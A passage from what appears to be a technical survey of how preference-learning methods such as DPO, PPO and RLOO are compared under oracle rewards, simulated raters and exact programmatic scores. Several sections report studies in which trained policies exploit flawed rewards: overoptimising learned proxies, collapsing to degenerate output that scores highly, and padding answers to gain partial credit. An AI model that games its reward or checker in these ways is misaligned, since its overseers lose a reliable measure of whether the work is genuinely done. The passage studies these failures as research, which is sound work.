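Two verdicts from the simulated rater on the same pair agreed 62% of the time on average. If the rater prefers one response with probability $p$, two verdicts agree with probability $1-2p(1-p)$, so the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.19. If the assessment pairs are similar and the win rate is near 50%, the total variance is 0.25, of which only 0.06 comes from differences in $p$. Using probabilities instead of random verdicts then removes about three quarters of the variance. The standard error on 2,048 prompts falls from 1.1 points to 0.5, and random verdicts would need more than four times as many prompts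 to match that.

Counting a win whenever $p$ is above one half would also remove the randomness, but it would measure the share of prompts on which the policy is more likely to win than lose, rather than its expected win rate. A policy with $p = 0.55$ on every prompt has a win rate of 55% among the simulated raters, but this rule would give 100%.

The remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts and the responses sampled from each model. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the variance from responses, while adding prompts reduces both. The researchers also averaged their results over five random seeds, which reduces the variation between training runs.

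## Comparisons scored by a program or formula

Sun and colleagues' oracle gave consistent labels and scores, but it was a neural network trained on preference data, so a policy could exploit its errors. A program that counts the words in a response has no learned errors to exploit, because the word count is itself the goal. Anyone with the code can also recompute the scores years later. Old Arena-Hard results can no longer be recomputed, because OpenAI has retired the model that judged them.

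In small problems, a formula removes sampling error too. If a prompt has only a few possible responses, a policy's expected reward is a short sum,

$$V(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y),$$

so the experimenter does not have to draw responses and average their scores.

### A bandit with three responses

In a bandit problem, the learner makes a single choice from a fixed set of options and receives a reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, good, fair and poor, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its expected reward is 0.8.

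With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal KL-regularised policy multiplies each of these probabilities by $e^{r/0.5}$. The products are 10.92, 2.96 and 0.40. Dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 76.5%, 20.7% and 2.8%, which yield an expected reward of 1.74 and a KL divergence of 0.82 nats. The expected reward calculated this way has no sampling error, whereas an estimate from 100 sampled responses would have a standard error of 0.05.

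DPO has to work from labels. Suppose each of the three pairs gets one label, drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model. There are eight possible datasets, and they lead to four results if training runs until the loss stops falling:

| Labels | Probability | DPO's policy | Reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response wins twice | 64% | Always good | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Fair response wins twice | 20% | Always fair | 1.00 | 0.54 |
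| Poor response wins twice | 3% | Always poor | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Each response wins once | 13% | Reference policy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | | | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Fitting a reward model to the same three labels and then maximising its score with the KL penalty gives the same four policies as DPO, because DPO's loss is the reward model's loss written in different variables when every response has its own adjustable probability. With either method, the gap between 1.59 and 1.74 therefore comes from learning from three labels instead of the true rewards.

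In 64% of datasets, however, the label-trained policy has a higher reward than the policy computed from the true rewards. It moves 1.61 nats from the reference policy, about twice as far as the other policy, because unanimous labels cancel the effect of the KL penalty. When the score includes the penalty, the policy computed from the true rewards scores 1.33, which is higher than any other policy can score. An experimenter with one dataset and perfect scores who reported reward without KL divergence could still conclude that training on three labels works better than using the true reward function.

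DPO and training against a separate reward model can lead to different policies when the policy lacks a separate parameter for each response, as is the case for language models. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with two bandits, each with three actions and known rewards. In the first, DPO's policy class can express only a constant reward, so DPO returns the reference policy, while a separate reward model from a larger class leads to a better policy. In the second, DPO's policy has the higher true reward.

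*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) analyses linear rewards and log-linear policies, assuming that each method solves its optimisation problem exactly. With $n$ labels, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two-stage method comes within $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ of the best value of its objective and DPO within $d_P/(\beta n)$, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the dimensions of the reward and the policy. Quadrupling $n$ halves the first bound and quarters the second, while halving $\beta$ doubles the second. The choice of $n$ and $\beta$ can therefore also favour either method, even when the scoring is perfect.

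### When the best responses are rare

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) used a larger bandit to study when a method needs fresh responses from the current policy. Each prompt was a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and each response was a string of ten such tokens. Each token had a known reward, and a response's reward was the average of its tokens' rewards. They compared a reward function that peaked among tokens the reference policy rarely produced with one that peaked near the policy's most likely tokens.

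They first trained policies to imitate the best of several sampled responses. For a fixed total number of samples, drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches rarely. Stale samples slowed learning much more under the first reward function, because the policy had to move further from its starting point.

When trained on a fixed dataset from the reference policy, IPO learned a better policy than two methods that only imitate high-scoring responses. IPO raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Most of the gap closed when one of the imitation methods included a term that lowered the probability of rejected responses. Under the second reward function, IPO's lead over the better imitation method was smaller, and when responses were only one token long, imitating the best response beat IPO. An online version of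 IPO learned faster than the offline version and reached a higher reward under both functions.

The same pattern appeared in language models. Tajwar and colleagues labelled preference pairs with programs that scored responses by length. One program gave higher scores to shorter responses, and another gave higher scores to responses closer to the dataset's average of 203 tokens. DPO clearly beat plain imitation of the preferred responses when shorter responses scored higher, but the two did about equally well when responses near the average length did. An online form of DPO was the best method in the first case and had no clear advantage in the second. The online methods trained on a reward model fitted to the labels, and the program's scores measured the true result, as in the top right cell of the two-factor design.

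Both length rewards are exact, but a study that used only one would have reached a different conclusion about DPO from a study that used only the other. The two cases differ in how far the best responses lie from the reference policy. A comparison with an exact reward therefore needs several reward functions that vary in this distance.

### Sequences with a known best score

Small bandits are easy to analyse but also easy to solve. *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues, 2024) proposed a harder family of problems, called Ehrlich functions, that imitate the task of designing a protein. Researchers in that field often test their algorithms on a model fitted to laboratory measurements. Stanton and colleagues objected that blindly optimising such a model tends to reveal many false optima, which are easy to find but useless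 in the real problem. Gao and colleagues' policies exploited their learned proxies in much the same way.

An Ehrlich function scores a sequence $\mathbf{x}$ of $L$ symbols. Some symbols may never directly follow certain others, and a sequence that breaks this rule is infeasible. The function also has $c$ motifs, which are patterns of $k$ symbols $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ that must appear with particular gaps $\mathbf{s}^{(i)}$ between them. The score is

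$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases}\displaystyle\prod_{i=1}^{c} h_q\big(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{m}^{(i)},\mathbf{s}^{(i)}\big) & \text{if } \mathbf{x} \text{ is feasible,}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $h_q$ is the largest fraction of the motif present at any one position, rounded down to a multiple of $1/q$. Since the score is a product, a sequence that lacks every symbol of one motif scores zero however well it matches the others. The procedure that generates a function also constructs one feasible sequence containing all the motifs, so the maximum score is always 1.

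In one example, sequences have eight symbols from 0 to 3 and are scored on two motifs. The first motif is a 0 followed three places later by a 3, and the second is a 1 followed three places later by a 2. The sequence 0 0 0 3 1 1 1 2 contains both and scores 1. Changing the final 2 to a 1 leaves half of the second motif, so the score drops to 0.5. If a 1 may never directly follow a 0, changing the 3 to a 1 instead makes the whole sequence infeasible and therefore worthless, even though this edit also changes only one symbol.

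Stanton and colleagues tested the functions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best sequences. It solved easy functions quickly but had not solved harder ones after more than 500 million evaluations. The setting $q$ mattered most. With motifs of eight symbols, performance collapsed when $q$ fell from 8 to 2. At $q = 2$ the score rises only after four symbols are right, and the algorithm typically changed one or two symbols at a time.

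*Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) used four Ehrlich functions to compare ways of training a language model. The language model started from Pythia 2.8B and a set of sequences found by the genetic algorithm. In each round, it learned from all the sequences scored so far and proposed new ones, and the function scored 2,000 of them. One version imitated improved sequences (SFT), another used DPO, and a third used a new loss, MargE, which accounts for how much each edit raised the score. The comparison also included LaMBO-2, an algorithm designed for protein engineering.

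Every method quickly found the optimum of the easiest functions and made almost no progress on the hardest, so these functions did not separate the methods. Among the functions of medium difficulty, MargE did best on one with 32-symbol sequences and four motifs of four symbols, while LaMBO-2 did best on one with 128-symbol sequences.

DPO did worst among the language-model methods. Its average reward was well below that of SFT and MargE, and more scored sequences did not make its proposals more varied or more often feasible. Some DPO runs stopped early because the model no longer produced enough distinct sequences to start another round. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected sequences fell, and the share of infeasible proposals rose over the rounds. Chen and colleagues infer that DPO moved probability from known sequences to infeasible ones. Earlier studies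 of DPO described the same extrapolation error. A judge's preferences cannot explain it here, because the function defines which sequences are feasible.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than their scores. MargE had more information than DPO because it learned from the size of each improvement, while DPO learned only which of two sequences was better. The researchers also trained DPO with a different optimiser and at lower numerical precision. They tuned settings on only one function and chose them by validation loss. Many DPO models with a low loss wrote sequences in the wrong format. An extra check rejected those models, but a low loss still did not identify the settings that would produce the best sequences. A version of REINFORCE that used the exact rewards also stopped short of the optimum, but it ran with MargE's settings instead of its own.

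Chen and colleagues tested whether results on Ehrlich functions carry over to biology. They ran 64 versions of the genetic algorithm on small Ehrlich functions and on three complete tables of laboratory measurements. The correlations between the rankings on the Ehrlich functions and those on the laboratory tables were between 0.61 and 0.89. This is encouraging for people tuning genetic algorithms, but it does not establish that the ranking of DPO and MargE would also carry over.

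### One task with two rewards

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test of what a programmed reward changes. It compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. The researchers trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models to summarise Reddit posts, once with a learned reward model of the same size and once with a rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. A second task, helpful and harmless dialogue, used only a learned reward. For each algorithm and task, the researchers searched a grid of three settings with three values each.

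DPO was online in this study, so its results say little about DPO on a fixed dataset. The table gives win rates against the starting model for policies trained on the learned reward, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge:

| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
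| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points. GRPO's six-point lead on summaries could easily be chance. PPO's 11-point deficit to DPO is harder to attribute to chance, though it is one of many possible comparisons among 17 algorithms.

The judge's accuracy was 70%, which makes the highest win rates hard to explain. If it erred at random on 30% of pairs, a policy that truly won every comparison would appear to win only 70%. A measured 69% would mean a true win rate of about 98%, and a measured 75% would be possible only by chance. The trained and untrained models' summaries may have been easier to tell apart than the pairs used to measure the judge's accuracy, or the judge's errors may have favoured the trained policies, which had learned from a similar reward model.

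Spangher and colleagues charted test metrics for policies trained on the rule but gave no win rates, so their study cannot show whether the ranking changed with the reward. They report only that the order of algorithms by win rate roughly agreed with the order by ROUGE. The best settings allow a limited comparison. DPO did best with a KL weight of 0.05 under the rule and 0.30 under the learned reward. If the penalty mainly protects against a reward model's errors, other algorithms should also have needed a larger weight with the learned reward. Of 16 algorithms, six did, four needed a smaller weight and six needed the same. Even a consistent pattern would have been hard to interpret, because the two rewards have different scales and so the same weight gives a different strength of penalty.

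Mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same output every time, is clearer evidence of a difference. Spangher and colleagues warn that it sometimes produced artificially high learned rewards. One of their failed policies answered a post about a relationship by repeatedly writing "increa". That output would score near zero on ROUGE because the fragment doesn't occur in any sensible reference summary. But an excellent summary would also score low if it used different words from the reference.

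### Estimation error and specification error

The faults of the learned reward and of ROUGE are of different kinds. Let $r_{\text{want}}$ be the quality that the designer cares about, $r^*$ the reward that generates the labels, and $r_\phi$ a reward model fitted to those labels. Then

$$r_\phi - r_{\text{want}} = \big(r_\phi - r^*\big) + \big(r^* - r_{\text{want}}\big).$$

The first bracket is estimation error, which more or better data can reduce. The second is specification error, which remains no matter how many labels the researcher collects. Training directly on an exact reward removes only the estimation error. Tajwar and colleagues' shortest-response reward is an extreme case of specification error, since an empty response gets the highest reward.

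In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of a badly designed reward in an experiment with no estimation error. They wrote a set of rules that allows or blocks requests from an AI agent. A request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and whether it contains passwords, which gives 124,416 possible requests. Given one request and the decision, a 4-billion-parameter model had to name the smallest set of facts that forced the decision. For example, the rules block an email if it contains passwords and is addressed to a public website, and the smallest set is the tool, the destination and the presence of passwords. The model never saw the rules, but it had 30 turns to test altered requests or check whether a set of facts was sufficient. A program that could evaluate every possible request computed all the correct answers.

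The first reward gave 0.25 for a sufficient answer, 0.25 for recall (including the relevant facts), 0.15 for precision (leaving out irrelevant ones), 0.20 for an exactly minimal answer and 0.15 for answering properly. Over 25 steps of reinforcement learning, the average reward rose by 0.012, but the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of unnecessary facts rose from 0.5 to 2.0.

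The weights explain why padding raised scores. Suppose a decision has a single minimal explanation with three facts. Ignoring a small penalty for testing altered requests, the exact answer scores 1.00, an answer with one unnecessary fact scores 0.76, and an answer with one fact missing scores 0.47. A model that is unsure about a fact therefore loses 0.24 if it includes the fact unnecessarily and 0.53 if it omits the fact when it is needed, so including it gives a higher expected score whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 31%. The exact answer still scores highest, so a perfect optimiser would not pad. The problem is how the reward ranks imperfect answers, which affects a model that often cannot find the exact one.

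The evidence comes from one run and 24 test requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But errors by a reward model or a judge can't explain the effect, because the program scored every answer correctly.

Arunkumar and colleagues then raised the weight on an exact answer to 0.50 and subtracted 0.05 for each unnecessary fact. Under this reward, including a doubtful fact increases the expected reward only if the probability that it is needed is at least about one half. Exact answers rose from 63% to 83% on the 24 requests used to follow training, but only from 53% to 56% on 64 held-out requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second run, from a separately trained starting model, exact answers collapsed to 6%. The reward fell too, so the run failed because of optimisation, not because the model exploited the reward.

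The two kinds of error can look alike in a simple accuracy test. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) damages an exact checker in several ways and measures how often it prefers the worse of two answers. A checker that tests only for sufficiency prefers the worse answer 21% of the time. A checker that applies the right standard but misreads the answers does so 14% of the time at a noise level of 0.15 and 31% at 0.30.

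Random and systematic errors can affect training differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Random errors only weaken the training signal, multiplying it by Youden's $J$, the same factor that shrinks measured leads under a noisy judge. A checker that randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves 70% of the signal. When a reward model overfits noisy labels, it turns their random errors into systematic ones, which the policy can learn to trigger.

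A program can make systematic errors when it checks something defined outside its code, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Li's strict matching rule, for example, largely measured formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits several answer checkers and finds that most of their mistakes involve a stray full stop or line break after a correct answer. One checker also allows an error proportional to the size of the answer, so it accepts answers that are wrong by one, but only when the number is 10,000 or more. Its verdicts are exactly reproducible, so it accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 every time.

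## What an exact reward leaves uncontrolled

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward can rank every response correctly and still lead to slow learning, because it gives the likely responses scores that are too close together. Training on the true reward therefore may not be a method's best case, though experimenters often treat it as one and attribute any remaining shortfall to the method.

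### Same ranking, different spread

Their analysis turns on reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side depends on the size of the gap between two responses that the policy is likely to write, while accuracy depends only on the gap's sign.

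Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, GRPO and the REINFORCE variants, raise or lower a response's probability according to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. If the likely responses all have nearly the same reward, every advantage is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in $v$ therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the training reward and the true reward, however accurate the training reward is. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

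The bandit with a good, a fair and a poor response shows the effect. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy's probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If each response has its own logit (the adjustable number that determines its probability), the true reward at first rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\, A^*(y)\, A(y),$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage under the true reward and $A$ the advantage under the training reward.

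| Training reward (good, fair, poor) | Reward variance | Pairs ranked correctly | Initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.56 | 3 of 3 | 0.166 |
| 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.0056 | 3 of 3 | 0.017 |
| 2, 0, 0.1 | 0.61 | 2 of 3 | 0.104 |

The second reward ranks the responses perfectly, but the policy improves at a tenth of the speed. The third puts the poor response above the fair one, yet the policy improves six times as fast as with the second. A larger learning rate would compensate for the second reward if every prompt had the same problem, but not for a reward that separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, because all the prompts share one learning rate.

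Razin and colleagues also proved that, for policies with a separate parameter for each response, a perfectly accurate reward can be worse than a very inaccurate one. From any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward leads to arbitrarily slow progress, while some reward that gets almost every pair wrong leads to fast progress. Best-of-N sampling does not have this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it.

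### When a proxy overtakes the true reward

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the comparisons involved the policy's own responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by shrinking ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts. Then they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO on each of these rewards and on ArmoRM itself, with three runs each.

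Over roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM did, even though the most accurate proxy ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The proxies had the advantage because their scores varied more between responses to the same prompt. After the researchers scaled each reward to have a total variance of 1 over all prompts and responses, the variance within prompts was 0.26 for ArmoRM and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the proxies. About three quarters of the variance in ArmoRM's scores was therefore between prompts, which does not help in choosing a response. The shrunken version of ArmoRM had a within-prompt variance of 0.11, and the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with the better proxies.

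The lead was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies, as one would expect from overoptimisation.

Across six training rewards, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain, at 0.94. But six rewards is a small sample, and the researchers had built one of them to have low variance. The correlation with variance fell to 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy, and to 0.26 in another version of the experiment where the proxies' variances were all similar. High variance is also not enough without accuracy. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and those gains did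 not carry over to the true reward.

Policies trained on accurate rewards also tended to have a lower KL divergence at a given true reward. A proxy can therefore look better than the true reward when results are plotted against training time, but worse when they are plotted against KL divergence. Low variance is unlikely to explain why PPO-GT did worse than DPO in the sentiment experiment, because Rafailov and colleagues compared the two at equal divergence.

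Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that an error in the training reward can speed up learning. In their example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy starts with a probability of 0.01 on the best response and 0.2 on the mediocre one, its average reward is −0.62. Each logit grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, which is 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy can then concentrate on the mediocre response, after which its rewards hardly vary and learning stalls. If the training reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay under the true reward grows without limit as the best response's starting probability shrinks.

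A similar result appeared when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model was trained with exact rewards to satisfy two formatting rules at once. One reward gave half a point for each rule, and the other gave a point only when the response met both. When one rule was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the policy following only that rule, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. With other pairs of rules, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Both rewards give full marks to the same responses, so the choice of oracle affects how fast a policy-gradient method learns without changing the goal.

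### Reading an oracle run

An oracle run therefore shows what a method achieves within a training budget and with a particular reward shape, which can be well below the method's best. The shape matters more to some methods than to others. If the higher-scoring response is always preferred, DPO gets the same labels from rewards of 2, 1 and 0 as from rewards of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, whereas RLOO at first learns ten times as slowly from the second set. An experimenter could change which method wins just by compressing the oracle's scores. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform compression within a prompt, so the ranking of GRPO and RLOO could change too.

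The gap between a run on the oracle and a run on a learned reward also reflects both the learned reward's errors and the difference in spread between the two rewards. In Sun and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter experiment, the oracle run was about 21 points ahead, so any advantage in spread that the learned reward had was too small to make up for its errors. If the gap were smaller, the difference in spread could determine which run came out ahead. Training until the true reward stops rising would help, as would reporting the oracle's reward variance under the reference policy. Repeating the comparison with a stretched or compressed version of the same oracle would test the effect of spread directly.

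### Turning scores into labels

Methods that learn from comparisons need labels, which an oracle can supply in several ways. Gao et al. and Sun et al. always made the higher-scoring response the winner. Others draw each label from the Bradley-Terry model or flip a fixed share of labels at random. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* flipped 25% of labels because human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons.

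Deterministic labels show which response is better but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a good response beats a fair one 73% of the time if their rewards are 2 and 1, and 52% of the time if their rewards are 1.1 and 1.0. Enough labels sampled with these probabilities would show the size of the gap, but in the second case almost half of them would rank the worse response first.

The choice of labels can favour one method over another. When preferences are unanimous, DPO's KL penalty loses its effect but IPO's does not, so deterministic labels put DPO at a disadvantage wherever staying near the reference policy matters. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) tested versions of DPO and IPO that compare groups of responses. It assigned some labels by assuming that a 70-billion-parameter model's responses were better than a 7-billion-parameter model's, which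 is sometimes false. Comparing groups was clearly better with these noisy labels, presumably because mistakes partly average out within a group, but comparing single responses was best when labels were free of noise.

An experimenter can also use the oracle's preference probability as a soft label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes two methods that do this. Conservative DPO blends the ordinary loss with the loss for the reversed label, and GDPO shrinks the update as the probability approaches one half. A study that supplies only hard labels cannot measure the benefit of such methods.

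### Outcomes or decisions

All these schemes assume that people compare the rewards of what they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, questioned this for tasks with many steps, where a person compares two short segments of behaviour. Under the usual assumption, preferences depend on partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox and colleagues proposed that they depend on regret, the amount that the decisions in the segment cost compared with acting optimally. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

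$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$. Suppose one segment shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet, so it has the higher partial return. The second has the lower regret.

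Knox and colleagues compared the two label models, partial return and regret, on 100 small delivery tasks, each on a grid with a known reward. They labelled the same pairs of segments under each model, inferred a reward from each set of labels by assuming the model that had produced them, and computed the best policy for that reward. Regret led to near-optimal policies, as scored on the true reward, more often than partial return at every dataset size, with or without random noise in the labels. The difference in returns was significant at the 5% level in 86% of the comparisons. The true reward and the scoring were exact throughout, so the result depended on how the labels were made and interpreted.

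Preference labels based on partial return can fail to identify the better action. For example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins $w$ or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if $w=11$ and worse if $w=9$. Deterministic labels based on partial return rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so the better action can't be learned from them, however many there are. It could in principle be learned from labels sampled from a Bradley-Terry model, because these occasionally prefer the safe result to the win, but they do so only about once in 60,000 comparisons if $w=11$ and once in 8,000 if $w=9$. Labels based on regret favour the better action whatever the outcome of the gamble.

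Regret also predicted human choices better. On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, its average log loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. With few human labels, assuming regret produced near-optimal policies more often than assuming partial return, but with many labels both assumptions produced near-optimal policies.

In ordinary single-turn chat, the difference in regret between two complete responses equals the difference in reward, because both start from the same prompt and end the task. The distinction matters for longer conversations and for agents if the labels compare unfinished parts of a task.

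### From simulated annotators to crowdworkers

Even with a carefully chosen label model, people might rank the training methods in a different order. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlpacaFarm* by running the same methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with crowdworkers doing both the labelling and the judging. They built 13 simulated annotators by prompting several commercial language models in different ways, and flipped a quarter of their labels at random for training.

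A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did, roughly two thirds of the time. But when Dubois and colleagues trained and scored policies with this prompt alone, they saw no overoptimisation, and best-of-1024 sampling looked much better than PPO. With crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell, and PPO did better. Adding variability to the simulator reproduced the rise and fall.

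The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. On their measure of how much annotators vary, GPT-4 scored 0.10, people 0.35 and the noisy simulator 0.43. Randomly flipping labels seemed enough on its own to bring overoptimisation back, though the effect was strongest when the flips were combined with all 13 annotators. Overoptimisation does not always require noise, since Gao and colleagues saw a clear decline with noiseless labels and much smaller proxy models. Still, an experimenter who relies on a perfectly consistent oracle may conclude that a method can safely optimise for longer than it can with human labels.

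The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, for policies based on LLaMA 7B. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on best-of-N outputs.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
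| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The main reported rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.98, but it included existing models such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, which are easy to tell apart. For the six systems in the table with both scores, it was 0.94 because the two supervised models swapped places. That is good agreement, but only three of the six use a reward model, and three methods would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. DPO tied with PPO in the simulator but was not tested with people, so it is unknown whether the tie would have held.

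The simulator matched the results with people less closely on the size of the gains than on the order of the methods. PPO improved on the 10,000-example supervised model, its starting point, by about 10 points in the simulator and 11 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in the simulator but only 1.4 with people. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the gap between 5.2 and 1.4.

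Neither hyperparameters nor trained policies carried over reliably from simulated to human feedback. The suitable strength of the KL penalty differed between the two. When crowdworkers judged PPO policies trained on simulated labels, the policy from the noisy simulator won 43% of comparisons, no better than its starting point, even though that simulator's labels were better for comparing methods. The policy from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%.

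### GPT-4 as a check on the gold model

Human labels are expensive, so researchers more often check a gold-model result with a second language model. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this for BSPO. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, a study of which response pairs are worth labelling. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, used the reward model PairRM both to label new pairs and to score the results, and scored the same policies with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. They considered a policy to have hacked the gold model if its PairRM score rose and its GPT-4 score fell.

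In a single round of training, labelling the pairs with the smallest differences in implicit reward worked better than labelling random pairs, and labelling those with the largest differences worked worse, according to both evaluators. This fits Oh and colleagues' finding that an active strategy favouring large differences gave no consistent gain over random selection.

The highest-scoring way to spread the labelling over three rounds depended on the evaluator. Under PairRM, an even split scored highest, with a win rate of 19.6% against 19.4% for labelling most pairs early and 19.1% for labelling most pairs late. Under GPT-4, early labelling scored highest, at 13.5%, against 13.1% for the even split and 12.1% for late labelling. With 805 prompts, each score has a standard error of more than a percentage point, so neither evaluator's scores reliably distinguish the strategies.

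This kind of check can expose gains that appear only when the gold model does the scoring. It can't show that people would agree, because the second judge may share some of the gold model's tendencies, such as scoring longer responses higher. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their synthetic set-up might still introduce unknown biases.

### Optimising a reward and tolerating a wrong one

The case for ranking methods under an oracle is that results obtained with a learned reward depend partly on the reward model. An oracle ranking shows only which method best optimises a given reward, which is directly useful when a program can also compute that reward in deployment.

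Most developers who train on human preferences have no such program. They need a method that still works when the reward is wrong, which an oracle study cannot test because its reward is always right. In the example of the three summaries, optimising the true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 gives an average true reward of 1.00 for the exact solution at $\beta=0.05$ and 0.79 for the more cautious one at $\beta=0.5$. Optimising the faulty proxy that overrates the padded summary gives average true rewards of 0.12 and 0.42. A developer who chose $\beta$ from an oracle study would therefore pick 0.05, which does worse with the faulty proxy.

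Comparing methods only under an exact reward also tends to favour those that optimise hardest. BSPO avoids text unlike its reward model's training data, and PEPO takes the lowest probability from several policies. With an exact reward, these precautions have no reward errors to guard against and can limit how much the policy improves.

How much optimisation a reward model can withstand also depends on the kind of reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores with one trained on both the scores and the expert's written feedback. The policy overoptimised the scores-only proxy within 200 steps in every round, even though the researchers updated that proxy with new expert scores between rounds. The proxy trained on both was significantly more robust to overoptimisation. A run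 that used the expert's own scores as the reward would not have revealed this difference.

Experimenters can study how well methods tolerate reward errors by deliberately damaging an exact reward for training and keeping the original for evaluation. Wen and colleagues did something similar by flipping different shares of a gold model's labels, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* damaged an exact checker in several ways. Training each method at several levels of damage would show where the ranking changes. Realistic errors are hard to choose, and the choice matters because a method that copes well with random errors may fail on systematic ones.
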